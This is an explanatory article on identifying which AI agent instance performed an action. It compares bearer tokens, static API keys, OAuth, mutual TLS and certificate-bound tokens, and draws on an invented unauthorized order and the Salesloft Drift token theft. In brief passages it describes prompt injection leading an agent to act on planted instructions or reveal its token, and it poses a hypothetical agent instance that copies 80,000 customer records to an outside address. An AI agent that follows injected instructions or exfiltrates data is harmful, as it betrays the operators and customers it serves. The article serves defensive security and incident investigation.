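# Bearer Tokens, Proof of Possession and Identifying Which AI Agent Acted

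## What has to be identified when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is software that calls a language model and a set of tools in a loop until it finishes a task. To use a tool that belongs to someone else, such as a supplier's ordering service, the agent presents a credential, a piece of data that the service checks before carrying out the request. The service then logs the request. If it later turns out that nobody wanted the request, investigators start from that log entry and try to trace the request to the agent that made it. Establishing from evidence which entity performed an action is called attribution.

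The log entry records a credential, not an agent. How safely investigators can infer the agent from the credential depends on the type of credential and how the agent's operator issued and stored it. It also depends on what they mean by "the agent", which is not obvious.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software that needs its own identity. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In the process it describes, a user or another system may start with a request. The agent gives the language model the available context, which can include instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results. The model's output helps the agent select a tool, the agent calls it, and the result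 goes back to the model as further context. This loop runs until the model or the agent's own code ends it. The tool may itself be another agent.

Under the same draft, the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that an attacker cannot get the model to disclose them. The process that holds the credential is therefore separate from the model whose output selects the action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* defines an agent in terms of the model, as something that takes action based on decisions made when the model runs. A credential that identifies the process does not necessarily identify where the decision came from.

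### An order at 02:13

In an invented example, a company runs a purchasing agent bought from a software vendor. Two copies, A1 and A2, are running with the same program, model and settings. During the night, A1 starts a sub-agent, S, to handle part of its task. At 02:13, a supplier's order service accepts an order that nobody at the company approved. The log entry records the time, the contents of the order, the name `purchasing-agent` and the fact that the credential passed the service's checks.

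A1, A2 or S could have sent that order. So could an outsider who had got hold of a credential.

### What "which agent" can mean

Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, separates the identities that may matter in a single interaction into software, an instance of that software, an operator and a principal (the party for whom the agent acts). Leaving aside the principal, who is not the agent, there are still at least seven things that an investigator could be asking about. Suppose that S did in fact place the order:

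| Level | What it names | Answer for the 02:13 order |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The organisation that runs the agent | The company |
| Agent software | The program and its release | The vendor's purchasing agent |
| Model version | The language model that the program calls | The model in the company's settings that night |
| Deployment | One installation, with its settings and permissions | The company's live installation, which covers A1, A2 and S |
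| Agent instance | One running copy | A1, if S runs inside A1's process |
| Session | One conversation or task within an instance | The task on which A1 was working |
| Sub-agent | A helper that another agent started | S |

All seven answers are correct but useful for different things. The supplier can use the operator's name to find out whom to call, and the vendor can use the release number to work out where to look for a bug. Stopping the orders without shutting down the whole installation requires knowing the instance or the sub-agent, and finding out why the order happened requires knowing the session. The company, the program, the model and the deployment would all have been the same if A2 had placed the order, so an investigator can get those four right and still stop the wrong process.

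Some of the levels also have unclear boundaries. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes separate fields for the platform, the model and the instance. The model field describes the main model in the instance's configuration, but the instance may route individual operations to other models. An accurate model field could therefore name a model that had no part in the 02:13 order.

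The word "instance" has a similar problem. McGuinness's blog post *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* defines it as a specific running thing, such as a container that started 90 seconds ago with its own key, one invocation of a cloud function, the copy of an application on one person's laptop, or a sub-agent process with its own key. A single request, a user session and a customer account are not instances. By this definition, S is its own instance if it runs as a separate process. McGuinness's draft is looser and allows an agent instance to be "a specific agent session, task execution, or runtime". If A1 serves three employees in one night, there is one instance under the blog post's definition but there could be three under the draft's. The narrower sense, one running copy, seems better for an investigation, since stopping a process and reading through a conversation are different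 tasks.

There is no settled list of what a record should contain. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from February 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still asking how agents might be identified within an enterprise and which metadata is essential.

### Keys, certificates and access tokens

Most attempts to identify which agent acted more reliably than by a name in a log use cryptographic keys. A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. With a sound algorithm, nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

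The private key makes digital signatures. To sign a message *m*, the holder computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

and sends *s* along with the message. Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*). The check succeeds if *s* came from the matching private key and fails if *m* has changed since. A valid signature is thus good evidence that a particular key signed particular content. It is weaker evidence about who was using the key. A private key is data, and if it sits in an ordinary file then any program that can read the file can copy it. If A1 and A2 both start from a disk image that contains the same private key, the order service has no way to tell their signatures apart.

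A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation or system called a certificate authority, that the holder of a particular public key goes by a particular name. The certificate is not secret, and it cannot prove identity without the matching private key. The authority chooses the name, which can identify a company, a machine or a single process.

TLS is the protocol that protects connections to web addresses beginning with "https". It encrypts the connection, and the server proves during the opening exchange that it controls the private key belonging to its certificate. Usually only the server does this, but in mutual TLS the client does too.

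An access token is a credential for using a service, usually for a limited time and a limited purpose. The usual framework for issuing one is OAuth, which lets software act for a user without receiving the user's password. OAuth has three technical roles:

- The client is the software that wants access. In the example this is the purchasing agent.
- The authorization server decides whether to issue an access token, after checking the client and, where necessary, getting the user's approval.
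- The resource server provides the data or function that the client wants, and checks the token that arrives with each request. In the example this is the order service.

Before 02:13, some copy of the purchasing agent, or the company on its behalf, obtained a token from an authorization server. The order arrived with that token, and the order service checked it. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash. A key-bound token, by contrast, is accepted only if the sender also proves control of a particular private key, which is called proof of possession.

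### Whether a client identifier names software or an instance

Every OAuth client has an identifier, the `client_id`, which is where the name `purchasing-agent` in the log comes from. *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) describes how OAuth originally expected clients to get one. A developer signs up with the operator of the authorization server and registers the application's name, its logo and the addresses the server may send users back to. The server then has some record of what the client is and who is responsible for it.

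The developer has registered an application. McGuinness points out that an agent platform registers one `client_id` and then runs many instances under it at once, so the services receiving its tokens get only the platform's identifier. A1, A2 and S therefore all appear as `purchasing-agent`.

Newer forms of registration change who vouches for the identifier but don't really settle what it names. With Dynamic Client Registration, the client registers itself on the spot and receives a `client_id` in return. This identifier may belong to a single installation, but Parecki objects that the server has no basis for trust, because anyone can register anything. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a working-group draft from November, makes the `client_id` a web address from which the authorization server fetches a description of the client. This ties the identifier to whoever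 controls the address, but copies of the client that use the same address still share one identifier.

People working on OAuth knew about the gap by November 2025, when the minutes of an IETF meeting recorded the need to identify "which install of a given app" is meant and to have a name for such a thing (IETF, 2025). A year later, at IETF 127 in San Francisco, the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, the IETF group on identity for workloads. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the session discussed the assumptions behind client identifiers, and concedes that the community has "not always been terribly precise" about the difference between a piece of software and an instance of it. The article gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent, and asks what the service at the other end needs to know. It reports no decision.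 A separate exploratory session that week dealt with the traceability of agents, and its IETF agenda set aside time to discuss the difference between logging and auditing.

McGuinness proposes keeping one `client_id` for the application and adding a separate instance identifier to the token. A trusted issuer creates this identifier, which must be unique and stay the same for the life of the instance. McGuinness argues that the number of registrations alone makes it impractical to register every instance as its own client. For example, 1,000 hosted agents that each start five short-lived sub-agents a day would produce about 1.8 million registrations a year. The service would also be unable to treat the application as a single unit, because policy would be spread over thousands of unrelated identifiers. As of December 2026, the proposal is an individual's draft and not a standard.

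Flanagan warns, however, that identifiers which let services link an agent's activities could also reveal a great deal about the person using it, such as a medical condition or a search for a new job. Which information is necessary depends on why someone wants to identify the agent, and for some purposes a service may not need to identify it at all. Attribution is one of the more demanding purposes, but it would be enough for the order service to log an identifier that means nothing to outsiders and that the company can later match to a running copy. The service does not have to know what A1 is at 02:13.

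### Authentication, authorization and attribution

Authentication establishes which identity is making a request, and authorization is the decision whether to allow it. Both happen when the request is made, and a service can do one well with little help from the other. As Flanagan notes, knowing which software is calling reveals very little about whether it should be allowed to proceed, and a service can confirm that an agent has authority without knowing who gave it. Attribution comes later and usually needs more evidence than either.

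McGuinness describes a hypothetical incident in which an instance of a vendor's planning agent, acting for a user called Alice, copies 80,000 customer records to an outside address. Alice had approved that type of access, the token was valid, the client was registered, and the proof of possession matched the right key. All the service's checks worked as designed. But the vendor runs thousands of instances, and the log does not record which of them made the call, or whether another instance had started it. The enterprise therefore cannot tell whether revoking one instance is enough or whether the vendor has to disable the agent for every customer.

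The 02:13 order is the same kind of case. Nobody at the company wanted it, so it was unauthorized in the everyday sense, but the order service had authorized it in the technical sense.

### Four steps from a log entry to an agent

To get from the log entry to the claim that A1 placed the order, an investigator has to establish four things.

1. The credential was valid. The order service can check this for itself: the token came from an authorization server that it trusts, had not expired, and allowed orders. On its own, this shows that somebody presented a working credential for `purchasing-agent`.

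2. Only one instance could have used the credential. This condition is exclusivity. It fails if A1 and A2 load the same token or key from shared storage, if A1 passes its credential to S, or if a thief has a copy. The order service can seldom see any of this from its own side. The evidence has to come from the company, which knows (or ought to know) how it issued the credential and where it kept it.

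3. The proof covers the recorded action. This condition is request binding. A proof may show only that A1 opened a connection, or that it called a certain address, while the log records an order for 400 laptops. If the proof does not extend to the contents of the order, some component between A1 and the service could have changed the quantity on the way.

4. The instance's own process chose the action. This is the question of origin. Even if A1's key signed exactly this order, another program on the same machine might have got A1 to sign it. Or the decision did come out of A1's loop, but only because the model had read a web page in which an attacker had planted instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. Or an employee simply asked for the laptops. To separate these cases an investigator needs records from inside the agent, such as the instructions it received, the model's outputs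 and the results of earlier tool calls.

A gap at one step limits what investigators can conclude, but the rest of the evidence is still useful. If the proof covers the whole order but A1 and A2 share a key, investigators know exactly what was ordered and that a holder of the key signed it, but not which copy did. If only A1 could have used the key but the proof covers only the connection, they can show that A1 was connected at 02:13, but not yet that it asked for 400 laptops.

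## Bearer tokens and what their use proves

The order service in the 02:13 example could have accepted a static API key or an OAuth bearer token. Both are strings that the agent sends with its requests, and the service checks only whether the string is valid.

### Static API keys

An API key is a long random string that a service creates for a customer. An administrator at the company generates the key in the order service's settings and pastes it into the agent's configuration. The agent then sends the key with every request, and the service looks up which account it belongs to and applies that account's permissions. Many keys work until someone deletes them.

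Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* describes this arrangement in Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams. An administrator creates a long-lived token in the system that Copilot will query, typically under a user account or a service account (an account meant for software), and uploads it to Microsoft. Copilot sends the token whenever a user's prompt leads it to query that system. Three in four Copilot plugins can work this way. The queried system's log is likely to show the account under which the administrator created the token, regardless of who or what made the call.

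A service that receives a static key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026).

### OAuth bearer tokens

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how an agent obtains and uses an OAuth token. For the purchasing agent, the sequence would go roughly as follows:

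1. The agent calls the order service without a token. The service refuses with the status code 401 and tells the agent where to find details of the authorization server.
2. The agent opens a browser page at the authorization server, where an employee approves the access.
3. The authorization server sends back a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens later.
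4. The agent sends its request again with the header `Authorization: Bearer`, followed by the access token. It does the same on every later request.
5. The order service checks the token and carries out the request if the token allows it.

When an agent works at night, no user is at a browser to approve its access. The agent can use a refresh token from an earlier approval, or authenticate to the authorization server in its own name and skip the second step.

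The header in step 4 comes from RFC 6750, the IETF's 2012 standard for bearer tokens.

Some access tokens are random strings, and the service has to ask the authorization server what they mean. Others are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which carry a readable set of statements called claims. After decoding, the token behind the 02:13 order might contain these:

| Claim | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
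| `iss` | The company's authorization server | Who issued the token |
| `sub` | `purchasing-agent` | Whom the token is about |
| `client_id` | `purchasing-agent` | Which registered client requested it |
| `aud` | `order-service` | Which service should accept it |
| `scope` | `orders:create` | What it permits |
| `iat` | 01:40 | When the server issued it |
| `exp` | 02:40 | When it expires |
| `jti` | `7f3c91` | The identifier of this particular token |

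A JWT also carries a digital signature, which the authorization server creates when it issues the token. The signature shows that the server issued these claims and that nobody has altered them since. It does not prove who sent the request, though it is easy to misread that way. The agent signs nothing, and the signature is the same on every use, so a copied token passes the check as well as the original does.

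None of the claims in the example names A1. Even if the authorization server added an instance identifier, as McGuinness proposes, the identifier would show only which instance the server issued the token to, not which instance sent it.

### What the 02:13 entry proves

Let *H* be the set of all the people and programs that had access to the token at 02:13. If the order service did its checks properly and logged the result honestly, the entry proves that

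sender ∈ *H*

and nothing narrower. Someone presented a valid string. Exclusivity requires *H* to have exactly one member, and neither the token nor the log entry shows how many it has.

Careless handling can add to *H* even when A1, A2 and S do not share credentials. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes a configuration file for the Claude desktop application whose permissions let any user or process on the machine read the API keys in it. Trail of Bits also found that users commonly type credentials into the chat and rely on the model to pass them to the right tool. A malicious tool server could take them from the conversation history. Faults in lower layers of software can also expose tokens. The IETF's *RFC 9449*, the standard for DPoP, lists Heartbleed and several other well-known leaks of this kind as a reason for binding tokens to keys.

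The token doesn't provide request binding either, since it is the same string whether the order is for 4 laptops or 400. TLS protects the order only within a single connection, so a gateway that decrypts and forwards the company's traffic could change the order and send it on with the valid token.

An investigator can learn more if the order service also logged the token's `jti`. The authorization server may have recorded when it issued that token, to which network address and after what kind of login. If the company gave each instance its own token, this record would show that the token used at 02:13 was issued to A1. The investigator would still need evidence from the company that only A1 had it.

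### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, someone used stolen bearer tokens on a large scale. Salesloft made Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft held OAuth tokens that let Drift work with those companies' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the incident, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Larsen told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". That is not a count of confirmed thefts, and Salesforce spoke of a "small number" of its customers. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the thieves also had valid tokens for services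 other than Salesforce, such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims and published a detailed timeline. The times below are in UTC. The entries for 9 to 17 August come from Cloudflare, and both companies reported the revocation on 20 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August, 11:51 | The thief tests an API token from a Cloudflare customer, which turns out to be invalid |
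| 12 August, 22:14 | The thief enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift credential and lists the types of data in it |
| 13 August, 19:33 | The thief looks up how Salesforce stores support cases and runs a broad query on them |
| 14 August | Over several hours, the thief counts accounts and users and studies how Cloudflare handles cases |
| 16 August, 19:28 | The thief counts the support cases |
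| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | The thief exports the text of the cases |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | The thief deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce access and refresh tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables the Drift user account and removes Salesloft's software |

Salesforce had accepted a valid credential for the Drift integration, so the thief's activity appeared under the integration's name. Larsen and colleagues at Google therefore told other customers to review unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the login activity of the Drift application and the queries that Salesforce had logged. Deleting the export job did not remove those logs, and Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from what was left.

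Investigators distinguished the thief from the agent using details unrelated to the token. Google and Cloudflare published the network addresses the thief connected from. Cloudflare listed one address at Amazon Web Services and one at the hosting company DigitalOcean, which the thief used for the final export. Google's longer list included many exit addresses of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Both companies also published user-agent strings, which are labels that a program attaches to its own requests. One was `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`, which Google classed as malicious. Another was `python-requests/2.32.4`, the default label of a popular programming library, which a lot of legitimate software also sends.

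These clues worked because the thief connected from unfamiliar places with unfamiliar tools. The sender chooses the user-agent string, so a more careful thief could have copied Drift's. A thief working from inside Drift's own systems might also have connected from its addresses. For the 02:13 order, the same method could help distinguish the company's agent from an outsider. It would probably not help tell A1, A2 and S apart, because they run the same program and may well reach the internet through one address.

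Behaviour is another clue, since a website chat agent has little reason to export every support case. *AI Identity* (2026) rejects behaviour as a way of identifying an agent because the same prompt may lead to quite different actions on different occasions. That objection seems too strong for a case like Drift, where the activity was so far from the agent's job. It does apply to the purchasing agent, whose job is to order laptops, because an unwanted order looks much like a wanted one.

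### What key-bound tokens would have changed

If Salesforce had accepted only key-bound tokens from Drift, the thief would also have needed Drift's private key. How much harder that would have made the theft depends on where Salesloft kept the key.

Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thief access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. That suggests one credential could retrieve all the others from a single store. If Salesloft had kept the private keys in the same store as ordinary data, the thief could presumably have copied them too and signed requests from anywhere. The logs would then have been even more misleading, because they would have shown the integration's name with a successful cryptographic proof.

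If the tokens had been bound to keys in separate hardware that never releases them, a thief with only the token store could not have used the tokens from an outside server. A thief who had also taken over Drift's running software might have been able to get signatures from the hardware, but only while that access lasted.

On 1 September 2025, Krebs on Security reported that it was still unclear how the attackers had obtained all the tokens. We can't say that key-bound tokens would have stopped them without knowing how far into Salesloft's systems they got. RFC 9449 presents its own key-binding mechanism only as an extra layer of defence for when tokens leak.

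### How agents authenticate to tools in late 2026

MCP is a useful guide to current practice because it is widely used. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that MCP's software kits were being downloaded over 400 million times a month. An agent uses MCP to reach an MCP server, a program that offers it one or more tools. The supplier's order service would be an MCP server if agents reached it through MCP.

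Authorization is optional in the revision of 28 July 2026. A server that supports it and communicates over the web should follow the OAuth sequence above. The agent must send the bearer header with every request and must not put the token in the web address. When the agent requests a token, it must name the server where it intends to use the token, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other server.

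Local servers, which run on the same machine as the agent and exchange data with it directly, should instead take their credentials from the environment. These credentials are often stored in environment variables, which are settings that a program passes by default to any process it starts. If A1 has an API key in an environment variable and starts S as a new process, S will normally have the key too.

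The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids servers from forwarding an agent's token to another service. Its *Security Best Practices* explains that the second service's log may show the request under a different identity from that of the server that forwarded it, which makes incidents harder to investigate. The protocol's July revision removed sessions, so investigators can no longer use a protocol-level session identifier to group an agent's requests.

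*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes to authorization in that revision of MCP. One ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so the client does not reuse them elsewhere. None of the six requires the client to prove possession of a key when it uses an access token.

Two pending proposals deal with agents' credentials more directly. SEP-1932 would add DPoP, in which the client signs a small statement for each request. SEP-1933 would add workload identity federation, in which an MCP server trusts a short-lived token from the platform where the agent runs. In March, Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* (2026) described both as in review. According to the blog post *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud*, SEP-1932 was in conformance testing on 2 July and SEP-1933 was still a draft on 25 August.

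Neither was on the Model Context Protocol project's list of accepted and final proposals in late November. The roadmap in Model Context Protocol (2026), which the maintainers updated on 16 November, still lists "finalize the specification" for DPoP as a task and assigns it to a working group that is only now forming. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, but the maintainers say the roadmap is not a firm commitment. So as of early December 2026, an agent that follows the published rules for remote servers uses bearer tokens.

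Workload identity federation does not necessarily change that. MintMCP's *Workload identity federation*, the documentation for a commercial MCP product, describes an agent that gets a short-lived token from its own platform and sends it in the ordinary bearer header. This is an improvement because nobody has to store a long-lived secret in the agent, but anyone who copies the token can still use it until it expires. The same is true of JWT-SVIDs, the token form of SPIFFE credentials.

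### How common static keys are

The largest of three recent measurements is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). The researchers probed remote MCP servers on the internet and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth and 2,312 (29%) used a static token or API key. Nearly half of the servers that required a credential thus used a static one.

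*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) covers more than 5,200 open-source MCP server implementations. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on long-lived static secrets and only 8.5% used OAuth. Skverer's employer, Astrix, has an interest in the result because it sells security products for this kind of credential. But the results may differ from the first study's mostly because the two studies covered different kinds of servers. The first looked only at live remote servers, whereas open-source implementations include many small projects that people run on their own machines.

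*Exposed by Design* (2026) found similarly poor authentication in another sample of live servers. Of the 414 internet-facing servers it audited, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Most had either no authentication or a static bearer token, and in the reported cases the static tokens were often predictable or empty. A log entry that records a successful check of an empty token proves almost nothing about the sender.

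All three studies count servers or implementations, not requests, so a hobby project counts as much as a service with millions of users. The OAuth figures also don't measure proof of possession, since OAuth tokens are bearer tokens unless they are bound to a key.

### Whether short lifetimes and audience restrictions are enough

The case for keeping bearer tokens is that key binding adds work, and simpler precautions may remove most of the danger. A token that expires after five minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day, and a thief can't use a token at the payroll service if only the order service accepts it. McGuinness argues for key binding when authority passes through several agents, but also writes in *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens* that "many internal workload deployments are fine with bearer semantics". Model Context Protocol's *Authorization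 Security Considerations* (2026) recommends one such precaution, short-lived access tokens, to limit the damage from leaks.

This is a reasonable argument about protection against theft, and the Drift case partly supports it. The thief came back to Cloudflare's data over five days, which would have taken repeated thefts if the thief had only five-minute access tokens. But one fresh five-minute token could have covered the final export, which lasted 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and an unauthorised order takes only a single request.

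If a thief also has a copy of the refresh token and can use it without any other proof, short-lived access tokens only make the thief renew more often. MCP requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for clients that cannot keep a secret of their own, which means replacing the token each time the client uses it. If the thief and the agent both try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect that a copy exists, but it may not be able to determine which of them is the thief.

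Audience restriction stops a malicious tool server from taking the token an agent sends it and using it somewhere else. It also stops a service from accepting, and logging, a token that an agent obtained for another purpose. It would not have helped Cloudflare, because the thief used the stolen Salesforce credential at Salesforce, where it was supposed to work.

Neither precaution ensures that only one agent can use the token. Suppose the authorization server issues a token to A1 at 02:12 that expires at 02:17 and works only at the order service. An outsider would have to copy it within those five minutes, so *H* is probably smaller than it would be with a permanent API key. But A1 can pass the token to S in a fraction of a second, and A2 can read it immediately if A1 and A2 share a cache, so a short lifetime helps least with the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

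The company could go further by giving each instance its own token, holding it only in memory and logging every use. With good records, that might be enough for an internal investigation to conclude that A1 sent the order, but the supplier would have to trust the company's account.

Even a perfectly careful company cannot reduce *H* to one member, because the agent must reveal the token to use it. The order service and any gateway that decrypts the traffic on the way receive a working copy with each request. MCP's security guidance warns that attackers can obtain tokens that a server has cached or logged and use them to make requests that look legitimate. If the company denies placing the 02:13 order, it can point out that someone at the supplier could have sent the order using the supplier's copy of the token.

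## Mutual TLS and tokens bound to a certificate

With mutual TLS, the agent must use a private key as well as a token. It never sends the key, so the order service can reject a copied token. The agent uses the key before it sends the order, so the service learns little about the order itself from the key.

### When the client signs

The opening exchange of a TLS connection is called the handshake. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, gives the sequence of messages for the current version, which the IETF reissued in July with minor changes. If A1 connects to the order service with a client certificate, the handshake goes like this:

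1. A1 sends a random number and a fresh public value for agreeing on keys.
2. The order service replies with its own random number and public value. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys, and they encrypt everything after this point.
3. The order service asks for a client certificate. It also sends its own certificate and a signature that proves it controls the matching private key.
4. A1 sends its certificate.
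5. A1 signs the handshake so far with its private key.
6. A1 sends a final check value, which it computes with a shared key, and can then send requests.

A1 normally uses its private key only in step 5. What it signs is

64 spaces ‖ "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify" ‖ a zero byte ‖ Hash(handshake messages so far)

where ‖ means that one piece follows another. The hash covers the order service's random number, so nobody can reuse a signature from an earlier connection. The order for 400 laptops is not in there, since A1 has not sent it yet.

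A1 then encrypts the order with a shared key, in a way that lets the order service detect any change made in transit. A1 doesn't sign the order or anything else it sends over the connection, however long the connection stays open.

A1 may not have signed anything that night. After a handshake, the server can give the client a ticket for resuming the connection later, and a resumed connection relies on a secret from the first one instead of a new certificate and signature. A ticket lasts up to seven days, but the server can keep issuing new ones, and Rescorla recommends limiting how long it does so. A program that copied the ticket and its secret from A1's memory could resume the connection without ever having the private key.

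A resuming client can also send data before the server has replied. Rescorla warns that TLS does not guarantee that this early data can't be replayed on another connection. If the order service accepted orders this way without further precautions, an attacker on the network could record A1's encrypted message and resend it without being able to read it, and the log would show two orders from A1.

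### Certificate-bound access tokens

Mutual TLS on its own authenticates a connection and does not involve access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, combines the two. It is a 2020 IETF standard, better known as RFC 8705.

A1 first connects to the authorization server over mutual TLS and requests a token. The authorization server computes a SHA-256 hash of A1's certificate, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and puts it in the token under `cnf` (for "confirmation"):

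`"cnf": {"x5t#S256": "Qm7x…"}`

A1 then connects to the order service with the same certificate and sends the token. The order service takes the certificate from the connection and accepts the token only if

SHA-256(certificate on the connection) = `x5t#S256` in the token

If the two differ, it must refuse the request with status code 401. Nobody can feasibly make a second certificate with the same hash.

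Now suppose that a thief has copied A1's token from a log. The outcome depends on what else the thief has:

| What the thief has | What happens at the order service |
|---|---|
| The token only | There is no certificate to compare with the token, so the service refuses the request |
| The token and a certificate of the thief's own | The handshake succeeds, but the certificate's hash is `t0Vd…` and not `Qm7x…`, so the service refuses the request |
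| The token and a copy of A1's certificate | The thief cannot produce the signature in step 5, so the service ends the handshake |
| The token, A1's certificate and A1's private key | The service accepts the order, and the log looks as if A1 had sent it |

The comparison doesn't use the name in the certificate. Campbell and colleagues point out that the resource server does not have to check who issued the certificate, because its only purpose there is to show that the sender holds the right key. A thief could therefore write "A1" in a self-made certificate and get through the handshake, but would still fail the hash comparison. If the order service skips the issuer check, an investigator should not rely on the name in the certificate, but can use the hash to find the authorization server's record of who received the token.

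The hash can also distinguish instances that share a name. In one of the standard's methods, the authorization server recognises a client by the name in its certificate, so A1 and A2 could hold different certificates that both name `purchasing-agent`. Another method is for clients with no credentials of their own. Each instance creates its own certificate and gets tokens that work only with that certificate. In both methods, A1 and A2 have different hashes unless they load the same certificate and key from a shared disk image.

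When A1 gets a new certificate, the hash changes and A1 needs a new token. To use a logged hash, the company must record which instance held which certificate and when. Issuing the certificates is a matter of workload identity.

An investigator should also check that the token was bound. If a client registered for certificate-bound tokens requests one over an ordinary TLS connection, the authorization server may refuse or issue an unbound token. The order service must be set up in advance to request a certificate, because the token arrives only after the handshake. If it never requests one and ignores the `cnf` field, it is treating the token as a bearer token.

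### Why mutual TLS does not give non-repudiation

Suppose the supplier demands payment for 400 laptops and the company denies ordering them. The supplier needs non-repudiation, meaning evidence that would convince a third party even if the actor denies the action. A complete recording of the TLS connection would not provide such evidence.

After the handshake, A1 and the order service have the same session keys. Let *k* be the key that protects data going from A1 to the service. The order travels as

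*c* = Encrypt(*k*, order)

and anyone who has *k* can produce *c*. When *c* arrives, the order service knows that it did not write the message itself, so the message must have come from the other end of the connection. This is a sound inference for the service, but an outsider can't make it, because the service could have encrypted an order for 400 laptops with the same key and put it in the recording.

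The supplier could not have forged A1's signature on the handshake, because it never had A1's private key. If the supplier kept the handshake messages, which ordinary request logs leave out, it could show that someone with A1's key had connected to this particular service, but not what they ordered. The signed messages have no field for the time of the connection, so any record of the time would depend on the supplier's clock and honesty.

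This isn't a fault in TLS, whose primary goal is a secure channel between two parties. If the company has no reason to doubt the supplier's log, this also makes little difference to an internal investigation.

### Proxies, gateways and load balancers

So far A1 has connected directly to the order service, but a supplier may put a load balancer, gateway or other proxy in front of it. A1's TLS connection then ends at the proxy, which decrypts the request and forwards it over a second connection, so the order service takes no part in the handshake with A1. Campbell and colleagues allow for this but do not specify how the proxy should securely pass A1's certificate to the order service.

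A common solution is for the proxy to copy the certificate into a header of the forwarded request. RFC 9440, from 2023, defines the `Client-Cert` header for this purpose. The order service then compares the hash of the certificate in the header with the hash in the token. But A1's certificate is not secret, and anyone with a copy can write the same header. The check works only if the proxy has verified the client's signature and deletes any `Client-Cert` header that arrives from outside, and if nobody can reach the order service except through the proxy. A thief who had the token and A1's certificate and could bypass the proxy would not need the private key.

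Even when all this is set up correctly, the order service's log records what the proxy reported. The proxy could also change the order before forwarding it, as it could with a bearer token. Investigators therefore need the proxy's logs and configuration as well.

Proxies on the company's side make it harder to tell the agents apart. If A1, A2 and S all reach the supplier through a gateway that uses its own certificate, the order service receives the gateway's certificate every time.

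*TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) recommends a narrower version of this arrangement, in which a sidecar, a small proxy program, runs next to each agent. The sidecar holds the private key and makes the outside connections, and the agent sends it requests within the same machine. An attacker who uses prompt injection to make the agent disclose its token still does not get the key.

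But a single connection from a sidecar may carry requests for many people. Krishnan and colleagues give the example of 100 users whose requests go to another service over one connection, each with a different token. The requests all use the same certificate, so only the tokens can distinguish the users. And if S can reach A1's sidecar, it can place an order under A1's certificate without having the key. Krishnan and colleagues note that the sidecar is a good place to log which tokens went where and when. To distinguish S from A1, it would also have to record which process sent each request.

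### Token Binding

Mutual TLS has never suited web browsers well, because a browser typically interrupts the user to choose a certificate when a server asks for one. Token Binding, which the IETF published in 2018 as RFC 8471 and two companion standards, was meant to give similar protection without client certificates. The client generated its own key pair and proved on each connection that it had the private key, and the server issued tokens that worked only with that key.

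Campbell and colleagues saw an advantage in OAuth with Token Binding because it avoids the need to create, distribute and manage certificates. However, they considered it infeasible until development platforms supported it better, whereas mutual TLS already worked in most web servers. They expected organisations to end up using both, in different environments.

The industry abandoned Token Binding, which Krishnan and colleagues attribute to several problems. Browser makers and developers of TLS software had to add and enable a new TLS extension, and the move to TLS 1.3 caused further difficulties. Proxies complicated the design. The keys were also long-lived, which gave each client a persistent identifier across connections. Such an identifier would help an investigator, but it also allows browser users to be tracked.

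This account comes from people proposing an alternative, and they cite no statements from the browser makers. The problems seem real, but it is hard to say how much each contributed to the makers' decision.

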